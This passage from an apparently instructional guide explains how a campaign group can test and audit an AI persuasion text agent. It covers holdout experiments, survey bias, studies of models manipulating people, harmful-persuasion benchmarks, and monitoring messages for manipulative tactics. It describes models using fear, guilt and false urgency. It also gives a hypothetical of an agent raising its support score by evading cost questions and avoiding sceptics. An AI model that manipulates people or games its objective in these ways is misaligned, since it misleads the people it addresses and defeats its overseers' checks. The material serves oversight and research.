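An agent that does well with a simulated audience may not influence real residents the way the clean-air group intends. To measure the effect of the agent's texts, the group has to compare the residents it tried to contact with similar residents it deliberately left alone.

### Holding some residents back

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that the organisation doesn't contact. The clean-air group should draw its holdout from the whole list before sending the first text, and save the names with the date. It should assign whole households, because people at the same address may talk about the messages. It also has to exclude the holdout from every channel it controls, including phone calls and uploaded advertising lists. A holdout doesn't make two advertisements comparable, since a platform may deliver them to different kinds of people.

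The analysis then compares everyone assigned to contact with everyone assigned to the holdout. A resident assigned to contact stays in that group even if a filter hid the text or she never replied. Researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis, or analysis by assignment. Counting only the people who respond is misleading, as the phone company's calls showed. There is also no way to identify the holdout residents who would have replied, because nobody sent them a text.

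The outcome measure should be one that nobody used to train the agent or choose its scripts. This rules out the support score, which people in the holdout don't have anyway. The evaluation needs a survey with the same questions for the treatment and holdout groups, preferably from a separate sender.

One survey after two weeks won't show whether support lasts. In the largest experiments, the effect of a conversation with an AI shrank by more than half within a month, and the effects of other campaign methods fade too. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) cites an experiment in which television advertisements raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points in an immediate survey, and another in which mail raised support by 3.0 points. Both effects had disappeared by a later survey. The holdout therefore has to stay uncontacted until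 the last survey, which is a serious drawback for a group that wants to reach the whole town within a year.

The group should also name the subgroups it will examine before it sees any results. If contact has no effect and an analyst tests 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Segments A, B and C would be sensible choices. Anything surprising that turns up elsewhere is an idea for the next experiment.

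### The 2008 Wisconsin experiment

In October 2008, a liberal organisation ran an experiment of this kind while trying to win Wisconsin voters for Barack Obama. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analyses the results.

The organisation used a statistical model to choose 56,000 voters it considered persuadable. Their average score for likely Obama support was 48 out of 100. Each was the only registered voter at their address, which reduced the risk that a visit to one person would affect another. This also made the sample fairly old, with an average age of 55. The organisation randomly assigned 7,000 voters to each of the eight possible combinations of canvassing, phone calls and mail, including no contact, so half of the voters, 28,000, were due a visit from a canvasser.

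Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred. Unless a voter strongly supported one side, the canvasser then delivered ten sentences about the economy, criticising John McCain and praising Obama. Canvassers spoke to about 20% of the voters on their lists and left a leaflet when nobody was home. Between 21 and 23 October, a survey firm that did not mention the campaign tried to phone all 56,000 voters and recorded the candidate preferences of 12,442.

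Among these respondents, 58% supported Obama. Support was 1.6 points lower among those assigned to canvassing than among the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.5. Bailey and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers in several ways, and every estimate was a loss of between 1.5 and 1.9 points. Some of these estimates were statistically significant and others fell just short of significance. They conclude that canvassing possibly reduced support for Obama and almost certainly did not increase it. The estimated effects of calls and mail were indistinguishable from zero.

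These figures are averages over everyone assigned to a visit, including the 80% who never spoke to a canvasser. If the visits affected only the 20% who did, the loss among them would be five times as large, or nearly 10 points. But the leaflets may have affected some of the others, so 10 points is better treated as an upper estimate.

### How a visit changed who answered the survey

Canvassing affected who answered the survey, but an analyst who checked only the overall response rate would have missed this, because the rate was 22.2% among both canvassed and uncanvassed voters. Being assigned to a visit made people who had not voted in any election since 2000 3.9 points less likely to respond, and people who had voted in exactly four elections 2.9 points more likely.

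Bailey and colleagues traced the difference to the call. Canvassed and uncanvassed voters with working phone numbers had similar voting histories, but the histories differed among the 16,870 people who agreed to take part, and differed more among the 12,442 who named a preference. The researchers suggest that people who seldom vote found the visit bothersome and avoided the next political conversation.

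An invented example shows how this can distort a result. Suppose the clean-air group texts 1,000 residents and leaves another 1,000 alone. Each set of residents includes 400 supporters, and the texts change nobody's mind. Among the residents who get no text, supporters and non-supporters both answer the survey at a rate of 30%, so 120 of the 300 respondents, or 40%, are supporters. The texts please supporters and annoy the others, so 36% of the texted supporters answer but only 26% of the texted non-supporters do. That again gives 300 respondents, but 144 of them, or 48%, are supporters. The clean-air group would report a gain of 8 points from texts that changed nobody's mind, and the overall response rate would be 30% in both sets.

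Bailey and colleagues could check for this kind of distortion because official records showed which of the 56,000 people had voted in the November election. They estimated how each kind of contact affected turnout, both for everyone and for survey respondents alone. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Contact | Effect on turnout, all 56,000 (points) | Effect on turnout, respondents only (points) |
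|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | +0.3 (0.4) | +1.5 (0.8) |
| Phone calls | −0.4 (0.4) | +1.3 (0.8) |
| Mail | +0.1 (0.4) | −0.5 (0.8) |

In the survey alone, canvassing would have appeared to raise turnout by 1.5 points, but the full records show no detectable effect. Canvassing had removed some of the least regular voters from the survey and added others who voted more regularly, so the canvassed respondents were already more likely to vote.

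Candidate preference can't be checked this way because the ballot is secret. The true loss of support was larger than 1.6 points if visits mainly drove Obama's opponents away from the survey, and smaller if they mainly drove away his supporters. The table shows how the main corrections deal with this uncertainty.

| Method | Treatment of people who didn't answer | Effect of canvassing (points) | 95% interval |
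|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents only | Leaves them out | −1.61 | −3.64 to 0.46 |
| Multiple imputation | Predicts their answers from known traits | −1.88 | −2.94 to −0.79 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Gives more weight to respondents who resemble them | −1.79 | −3.52 to −0.05 |
| Matching with a pessimistic assumption | Borrows answers from similar respondents, but assumes 3.5 points less support for Obama | −1.73 | −3.34 to −0.05 |
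| Heckman selection model | Allows unmeasured traits to affect both answering and preference | −1.55 | −3.29 to 0.01 |
| Non-parametric selection model | Does the same with looser assumptions about the form of the relationship | −1.88 | −3.95 to 0.17 |

The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the corrections depend heavily on known traits such as voting history and the model's support score. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports that data of this kind predicted only 0.5% of the variation in the Wisconsin respondents' preferences. A correction based on such weak predictors can hardly change the estimate, even if the people who didn't answer held quite different views.

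The narrow interval for multiple imputation also deserves some doubt. With 12,442 answers, sampling error gives a margin of about 1.7 points either way, and weak predictors can't reduce it much, yet the imputed result has a margin of about 1.1 points. The other intervals, which end close to zero, are probably a better guide to how certain the backlash is. The same doubt applies to the imputed loss of 3.7 points among people who had voted in at most two of the previous nine elections.

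Preventing the problem works better than correcting it. Bailey and colleagues recommend testing whether contact changed survey response rates within important subgroups, as well as overall. A survey before the campaign helps because it records the opinions of people who later drop out. Researchers can also try harder to reach some of the people who didn't respond, or randomly assign whole voting districts so that they can measure the outcome from official vote counts.

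### How common backlash is

Most campaign experiments have not found a loss of support like the one in Wisconsin. Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US elections. Contact within two months of a general election raised support by an average of 0.13 points among the people reached, or about one voter in 800, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of the 29 estimates behind this average was significantly negative. They estimate that the Wisconsin canvass lowered support by 9.4 points among the people it reached, with an interval from a loss of 19.8 points to a gain of 1.0.

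Many of the older studies were too small to rule out a loss of several points. The eight estimates for personal contact close to an election averaged a loss of 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more precise studies of canvassing with the organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016, and the average effect was again about zero. Canvassing in general elections evidently doesn't usually cause a backlash, but it can in particular cases. Bailey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans who learned that a Democratic candidate shared their views on abortion became less supportive of that candidate.

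The clean-air group has some reason for optimism, because its restriction resembles a ballot measure more than a presidential race. In ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party labels to go by, contact raised support for the campaign's side by an average of 3.2 points. But more than half of the estimates in that average come from a single study of mail, and none involves an AI agent.

The average effect can also be near zero when people moved in opposite directions. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early experiments to find more persuadable voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

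An experiment in Turkey found gains and losses from the same campaign. Before the April 2017 referendum on giving the president more power, volunteers from the main opposition party went door to door in Izmir province, urging people to vote No. Some described the worsening economy and rising terrorism, and others explained what the constitutional changes would do. Baysan (2021), in *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion*, randomly assigned 100 of 550 neighbourhoods to these visits and measured the effect using official results. Threats kept the volunteers from canvassing 20 of the 100, but Baysan's analysis kept those 20 in the group assigned to visits.

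The visits had no average effect on the No vote across all the neighbourhoods. Baysan had preregistered a plan to divide the neighbourhoods into four equal groups by their past vote for the opposition party.

| Past support for the opposition | Effect on the No vote (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.6 | 0.764 |
| Second quarter | −3.4 | 0.001 |
| Third quarter | +1.2 | 0.030 |
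| Highest quarter | +0.8 | 0.031 |

The loss in the second quarter of neighbourhoods is the firmest of these results. When Baysan used a stricter test that makes fewer statistical assumptions, its p-value was still about 0.006, while those for the two gains rose to 0.06 or higher. Without the visits, the No side would have won about 64% of the vote there, so the campaign lost votes in places where most people already agreed with it. The effects were about as large in the 2018 elections. The same quarter also showed a loss in 2019, though a change in turnout could explain that loss.

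Baysan suggests that people who blamed foreign threats for the country's troubles took the bad news as a reason to give the president more power. Neighbourhood results can't confirm this, because they don't show which individuals changed their votes. The referendum also took place under a state of emergency and heavy censorship, conditions very different from those of a dispute about vehicles near schools.

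Baysan argues that American experiments may have missed similar splits because few of them planned to look for opposing reactions. Kalla and Broockman did look for subgroup differences and found no clear pattern that held across elections. To find out whether its own campaign split residents, the clean-air group can ask their views beforehand and report the effect separately for those who started in favour, opposed or undecided.

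### How many answers a test needs

Suppose about half of the town supports the restriction, and the group wants to detect a change of one percentage point. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting an effect that is real. The number of survey answers needed from each group is

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.01² = 39,200.

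The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. At Wisconsin's response rate of 22.2%, getting 39,200 answers per group would require about 176,600 people per group, or over 350,000 in all. The Wisconsin experiment, with about 6,200 answers on each side, had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least 2.5 points. This helps explain why a loss of 1.6 to 1.9 points was borderline significant.

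The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a change of 5 points requires only about 1,570 answers per group. If the clean-air group texts half of its 20,000 residents and gets Wisconsin's response rate, it will have 2,220 answers from each half and can reliably detect a change of about 4.2 points.

A text agent is unlikely to produce a change that large across everyone it texts. At the West Virginia candidate's rate, 1.7% of recipients have a conversation. Even if every conversation turned an opponent into a supporter, support in the texted half would rise by only 1.7 points. Such a test couldn't show whether the conversations worked, though it could still detect a large backlash against the opening text, which goes to everyone in that half.

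### What a smaller organisation can do

Broockman and colleagues recommend four practices that make such experiments much cheaper, especially in combination.

- **Survey people before contact** and experiment only on those who respond. They are more likely to answer again, and their earlier answers absorb much of the random variation between people.
- **Ask several questions** on the same subject and combine the answers. In the researchers' own study, about abortion, a single earlier answer predicted 25% of the variation in the later one. A combined index predicted 81%, which cuts the required sample by about four fifths compared with having no earlier answers.
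- **Run the surveys online**, inviting people from a complete list such as a voter register. About 75% of participants answered again, compared with 35% by phone.
- **Give the comparison group a placebo**, meaning contact about an unrelated subject. In the abortion study, canvassers talked to these people about recycling.

In an example based on door-to-door canvassing, the four practices together cut the variable cost from over $1,000,000 to about $20,000. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston note in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that researchers have been reluctant to survey people beforehand for fear of changing the results. A resident who has just answered six questions about the restriction may well read the next text more carefully than a neighbour who hasn't. People who join a panel may also differ from those who ignore the invitation.

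The placebo suits a text agent particularly well. The clean-air group could send everyone the same opening text, inviting them to discuss local issues. When residents reply, the software would ask them a few questions about the restriction, then randomly assign them to discuss either the restriction or recycling. The group would later survey everyone assigned a topic, including people who left after one message. Both sets of residents were willing to chat, so the effect is no longer diluted by the 98% who weren't.

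With about 350 conversations, the group would have 175 on each subject. Suppose 60% of these people answer the follow-up survey, and their support on a scale from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of 28 points. The smallest effect the group could reliably detect is then

2.8 × 28 × √(2 ÷ 105) ≈ 11 points.

If the earlier answers predicted 81% of the variation, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 4.7 points. That would be enough to detect the immediate effects found in chatbot experiments, which were mostly between 7 and 13 points, but probably not the 3 or 4 points that remained after a month. Opinions about a new local restriction are likely to be less stable than opinions about abortion, so the real figure would lie between 4.7 and 11 points.

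An experiment in one town may be too small to detect harm. Ten groups running the same experiment in ten towns could combine their results and detect an effect about a third as large as one group could alone. A group working alone should publish its estimate with the margin of error, and shouldn't report "no significant harm" as though it meant no harm.

The placebo test measures only the effect of the conversation. It misses any irritation caused by the opening text, so the group still needs an ordinary holdout to detect that.

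### Knowledge, trust and people nobody contacted

The clean-air group wants informed support, and the simplest way to measure it is to count people who favour the restriction and can also give its approximate cost. The following invented results assume that the group surveys 1,000 residents from each side of the experiment.

| | Holdout | Texted |
|---|---|---|
| Support the restriction | 400 | 460 |
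| Support it and know the cost | 200 | 200 |

The texts raised support by 6 points but did not raise informed support. Counting informed supporters among everyone surveyed keeps the comparison fair even if the texts changed who knows the cost. If the group compared support only among residents who know the cost, those who got the texts might differ from those who didn't.

The survey should also test for false beliefs, such as the belief that the restriction will halve asthma admissions. If this belief is noticeably more common among the texted residents than in the holdout, the campaign has probably spread it, even if nobody has found the message responsible.

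Contact can also change what people think of the sender. Baysan offers this as another explanation for the Turkish results. The visits may have shown some voters how far the opposition party's views were from their own, so that they stopped supporting it in later elections too. To measure trust, the clean-air group can ask people in both arms of its experiment whether they would believe its next statement about air quality. It should also report how many texted residents opted out, and whether texts made people less willing to answer the survey. In Wisconsin, the evidence that canvassing made infrequent voters less willing to talk to a pollster was stronger than the evidence that it lost votes.

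Some effects reach people the system never contacted. If a texted resident repeats the asthma claim to a neighbour in the holdout group, the message affects both groups and the experiment underestimates its effect. The Wisconsin organisation reduced this risk by choosing people who were the only registered voter at their address, but it then couldn't measure these indirect effects. Baysan captured them by assigning whole neighbourhoods, but couldn't separate the effect of a conversation from that of a pamphlet or a neighbour's remarks.

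The clean-air group could text nobody on some streets and a random half of the residents on the others. Comparing untexted residents on the two kinds of street would show what spread by word of mouth. This design needs a larger survey, because neighbours tend to think alike. If 50 people answer on each street and their opinions have a correlation of 0.02, comparing whole streets takes about twice as many answers as comparing individuals (1 + 49 × 0.02 ≈ 2).

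A holdout within the town can't measure an effect that reaches everyone. If the local paper reports that a bot has been giving parents false figures about asthma, trust in the group may fall equally on every street, and the experiment will show no difference. To detect the fall, the group would need surveys from before the campaign and, ideally, from a similar town where it isn't campaigning.

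## Auditing messages and audience for drift

Survey results from a holdout take weeks or months, but the clean-air group can read its agent's messages the day they go out. Every week it can check how often the agent makes false claims or uses manipulative tactics, which residents the agent is reaching, and whether its support score is rising while independent measures stay flat. The group still needs the holdout, because how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) poorly predicts how much it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy).

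### Tactics and effects in the DeepMind evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the US (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). Each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, rated their view from 0 to 100, and rated it again after learning more. About a third read static cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with one of two versions of the model for at least five exchanges. Both versions had the same hidden goal, but only one had been told to manipulate.

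Participants who began on the opposite side counted as reversing their view if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or in agreement counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These percentages come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model without manipulation instructions | Model with manipulation instructions |
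|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model also affected some decisions. In the policy experiments, 34% of card readers agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39–40% of those who talked to the model. In finance, the share who staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment rose from 52% to 60–62%. The model had no clear effect on donations to a policy campaign or on either health decision.

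An LLM judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulation instructions and 8.8% of responses from the other model. The first model reversed 49% of opposing views and the other 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 9 points, so the tactics may have had some effect, but it was far from proportional to how often they were used.

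Instructing the model to manipulate people made it significantly more effective in 3 of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health. But the judge labelled only the policy conversations, so we don't know whether the model was more effective because it used manipulative tactics more often.

People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so their data can't show which explanation is correct.

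In the health experiments, the model without manipulation instructions strengthened 50% of views, compared with 58% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick to the supplied information. Participants rated it less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, against 4.3) and more repetitive than in the policy experiments. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

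The model's measured advantage depends on how persuasive the cards were. Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as most effective in finance, which is true relative to the cards, but the finance cards strengthened only 17% of views. The model with manipulation instructions strengthened a larger share of views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). A vendor who claims that an agent "doubles" support should therefore say what the comparison group saw. For the clean-air group, the obvious comparison is a leaflet, which might work better than the agent.

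Outcomes also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US differed from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table. In the policy and health experiments, for instance, people in India were more likely to sign up or commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their views. These tests pooled people who read cards with people who talked to the model, and most of the policies differed between countries, so the results show that people responded differently but not that the model's influence differed.

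An owner should audit tactics and effects separately, in the setting where the agent will work. A holdout survey may show nothing wrong if the clean-air agent frightens parents without changing their minds, and a review of its messages won't show how much influence the agent has if it persuades people with few recognisable tactics.

### What benchmarks and simulated users miss

A vendor may cite its model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, as evidence that the model is safe. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they test narrower things than a reader would expect from their names.

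*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will try to persuade someone of harmful ideas when instructed to. Its benchmark has 600 statements, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. The model argues with a simulated person who starts out disagreeing, and an LLM judge decides whether each reply is an attempt to persuade. GPT-4o made an attempt on 59 of 100 extremely harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. The benchmark counts attempts, not successes, because it would be unethical to test such persuasion on real people.

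*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade after the team disclosed its results to developers. The improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that it complied with almost every request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made attempts on fewer than 10% of the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. All these models now have successors, which need their own tests. Owners can run the benchmark with the software in UK Government BEIS's *APE*.

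The clean-air group will never ask its agent to promote violence, so a good result on this benchmark is weak evidence of how the agent will discuss penalty notices. The swings between releases are more relevant because they show that an owner can't assume a new version will behave like the old one.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, such as feigned friendship that keeps people talking. The behaviour being tested for appeared in 48% of responses, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text it has been asked to rephrase. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the 48% figure does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The benchmark also takes only one reply to each prompt, and the models tested are now at least two years old.

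Longer simulated conversations have a different weakness. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. The more manipulative a model was, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely associated with lost resistance. DeepMind found nearly the opposite with real people, who were less likely to change their views in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear. In *CogManip*, the same family of models played the user and judged the conversations, which may have inflated the correlation.

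Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When DeepMind replaced people with simulated participants, the share of Gemini's responses containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. Research on customer service suggests some reasons. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. They also found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian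 English.

These studies did not involve persuasion, but simulated residents could mislead the clean-air group in the same ways.

Results from even a realistic test might not carry over to another task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in settings that included bargaining, debating and selling. They ranked the models by manipulation rate in each of five settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With six models, any single correlation is very imprecise (it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant), but the results don't support choosing a text agent by a general "manipulation score".

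### A weekly audit of the conversations

The clean-air group should start by freezing a baseline. Before launch, it saves the model version, the instructions, the briefing and the definitions its reviewers will use. DeepMind's eight tactics are a reasonable starting list:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- maligning a group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions as sources
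- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The group should add evading questions about cost, a risk it already knows it has, and give examples of what is acceptable. For instance, mentioning the council's real consultation deadline is not false urgency.

The baseline also needs a fixed set of questions. In Zaman and colleagues' sales test, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and software compared each answer with the product's true record. Honesty depended mainly on how good the product was, and models misled buyers more when the truth would have lost the sale. The clean-air group should therefore include questions with unwelcome answers, such as "Will I have to pay if I drive a 2009 van?"

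Once the agent is running, the group draws a random sample of conversations each week, including those that ended after one reply. It should draw the sample itself, because a vendor could choose flattering examples. Reviewers need whole conversations, because a true remark about children's lungs looks evasive only when they can see that it followed a question about cost. They can also search for suspicious cases, such as conversations with unusually high scores, but should leave those out of the weekly fault rate. Random samples often miss rare faults, so a fault could still be present in 1% of all conversations even if a sample of 300 contains no example.

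An LLM judge can then list every factual claim and mark it as supported by the briefing, contradicted by it or absent from it. The group should record the number of unsupported claims per conversation as well as the percentage. The judge labels tactics separately. People label a random sample of the same messages without seeing the judge's labels.

The group repeats all of this after any change to the model, its instructions, the briefing or the checking bot. Even small changes in wording can matter. Yue and colleagues found that both harmful and benign instructions strongly affected how much DeepSeek-V3.2 manipulated. A supplier may also update the model without telling its customers, so the group should ask the fixed questions every week even when it has changed nothing itself.

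### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

DeepMind's judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57.3% accurate on a harder set made up largely of borderline messages. The researchers point out that the experts agreed more with the judge than with lay reviewers, but both levels of agreement were low. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with lay reviewers. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to fear, a better judge won't solve the problem, and the group has to sharpen its definitions first.

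Once the definitions are clear, the group can correct the judge's count. Let *t* be the true share of bad messages, *d* the share of bad messages the judge finds, and *f* the share of good messages it wrongly flags. The measured share *m* is then

m = d × t + f × (1 − t).

Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

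t = (m − f) ÷ (d − f).

Suppose the judge finds 80% of bad messages, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 10% of messages overall. The true share is

(0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 6.7%.

Of 1,000 messages, about 67 are bad, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 good messages, so nearly half of its 100 flags are wrong.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of good messages instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 9.1%, and at 7% it would be 4.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the corrected figure with a confidence interval. If the group had estimated the judge's error rates from 50 bad and 150 good messages, and the judge had then labelled 400 new ones, the interval around 6.7% would run from about 1% to 13%.

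The correction can become useless when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator, the gap between the rates at which the judge flags bad and good messages, is small. If a judge flagged 30% of bad messages and 10% of good ones, the denominator would be 0.2, and every point of error in the measured share would become five points in the corrected one.

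The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new messages as on the test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the method to compare scientific reviews, calls a similar assumption plausible but untested. DeepMind's results give a reason to doubt it. Its judge's scores on clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the clean ones. But in simulated conversations where Gemini had no instructions to persuade, the judge found any of the eight tactics in only 1.9% of responses, so its false alarm rate on ordinary messages must have been well below 5%.

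The group can avoid relying on this assumption by having people check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages every time. If they confirm 53% of the flags and find that 1.5% of the unflagged messages are bad, the true share is

0.10 × 53% + 0.90 × 1.5% ≈ 6.7%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that similarly combines the judge's labels with a correction based on human labels. The drawback is that people have to read many messages, because a sample of 100 unflagged messages would contain only one or two bad ones.

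### When a weekly rise is more than chance

The group needs to know how large a rise should worry it. Suppose 4% of messages were bad in the baseline period, and reviewers check 400 messages a week. The standard error of the weekly rate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.98 points.

An alarm three standard errors above the baseline is set at 4 + 3 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%, so it goes off at 28 or more bad messages. The table shows how often that would happen, and what happens if the group pools four weeks of results and uses the corresponding limit of 5.5%.

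| True share of bad messages | Chance of an alarm, one week (400 messages) | Chance of an alarm, four weeks pooled (1,600 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, no change | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 23% | 81% |
| 8% | 80% | Over 99% |

The weekly alarm catches a doubling to 8% in about four weeks out of five and gives a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. It usually misses a rise to 6%, so the group should use the pooled check as well. If the group sets separate alarms for ten tactics, it should expect a false alarm about every 30 weeks.

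Auditors should always compare the current rate with the frozen baseline. If a 4% rate rises by half a percentage point a week, each week looks much like the one before, but after eight weeks the rate has doubled. The baseline also needs a large sample. With 2,000 messages, the standard error of a 4% rate is about 0.4 percentage points.

These figures assume that messages are independent and labels are perfect, but neither will be true for the clean-air group. The agent would send about seven messages in each of roughly 350 conversations, or about 400 messages a week for six weeks. Messages in the same conversation tend to be similar. If their faults have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the weekly fault rate is 1.6 times as large (1 + 6 × 0.1). The alarm threshold then has to rise to 7.7%, and the alarm catches a rise to 8% in just over half of weeks. *On the limits and opportunities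 of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, and the group could resample whole conversations.

Judge errors make drift even harder to detect. With the judge from the earlier example, a true share of 4% shows up as 8%, and a true share of 8% as 11%. The alarm threshold for the judge's raw counts would be about 12.1%, and would catch the doubling in only one week out of four. Correcting the average afterwards doesn't recover the lost sensitivity. The group would need a better judge, more messages or more weeks.

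### Comparing the intended and reached audience

The group should also record whom it meant to reach and compare that intended audience with the people who received texts and had conversations. In this invented example, A is the petition signers, B is the residents who have barely heard of the restriction, and C is the unsure drivers of older vehicles.

| Segment | Intended audience | Residents texted | Residents in conversation | Agent's messages |
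|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 48% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Gap from intended audience | – | 10% | 28% | 35% |

The gap is half the sum of the differences, as in Meta's variance formula. For residents in conversation it is ½ × (28 + 8 + 20) = 28%. The columns show that the group's own targeting accounts for a gap of 10%, and that the rest appears because petition signers reply more often and talk for longer. Changing the contact list would therefore fix only part of the problem. The group might need a different opening text for B and C, or it could accept that texting doesn't reach them and send leaflets instead.

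Small samples produce gaps by chance. Even if every segment replied equally often, the average gap would be about 3% with 350 conversations and about 7% with the 58 or so in a single week. The group should make the same comparison by age, income and district, because a good balance between A, B and C could hide the loss of everyone over 70.

A changing audience can also distort the audit of messages. Suppose 3% of the agent's messages to supporters are bad, and 9% of its messages to sceptics. If each set of residents receives half of the messages, the overall rate is 6%. The agent then gets worse with everyone, at 4% and 12%, while the share of messages going to supporters rises to 80%. The overall rate is now

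0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%.

The dashboard shows an improvement even though treatment of both kinds of resident has worsened. Keeping the original half-and-half weights correctly shows a rise from 6% to 8%. Such a misleading improvement could easily happen in practice. The simulated prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiments made more false claims after training against a stubborn juror, and an agent under pressure to raise its score has an incentive to avoid sceptics.

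### When the score rises and nothing else does

Some drift involves no false claim and none of the listed tactics. The group can catch it by comparing the objective with measures that nobody uses to train the agent or choose its scripts. Suppose the six weeks produce these invented results.

| Measure | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average support score | 52 | 61 |
| Messages with a false claim or listed tactic | 4.1% | 4.4% |
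| Residents who asked about cost and got a figure | 81 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Residents who opted out after a conversation | 7 of 175 | 12 of 175 |

The score rose by 9 points, about three times its standard error, and the message alarm did not go off. But the share of residents who got an answer about cost fell from 90% to 56%, far more than chance would explain. The rise in opt-outs could be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the Friday comparisons favoured a script that changes the subject when someone asks about cost.

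A change in audience could also have raised the score, since petition signers give higher ratings and may mind a vague answer less. The group can test this by comparing the two periods within each segment. If the score rose and the answers about cost became rarer among residents in segment B as well, the change in audience isn't the whole explanation, and someone should read those conversations in full.

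Asking residents whether they felt manipulated is useful but can't replace this comparison. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research indicating that people who recognise a manipulative design can still be influenced by it, and others, like many donors who were shown the pre-ticked boxes, won't notice it.

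## Who checks the system, and when to stop it

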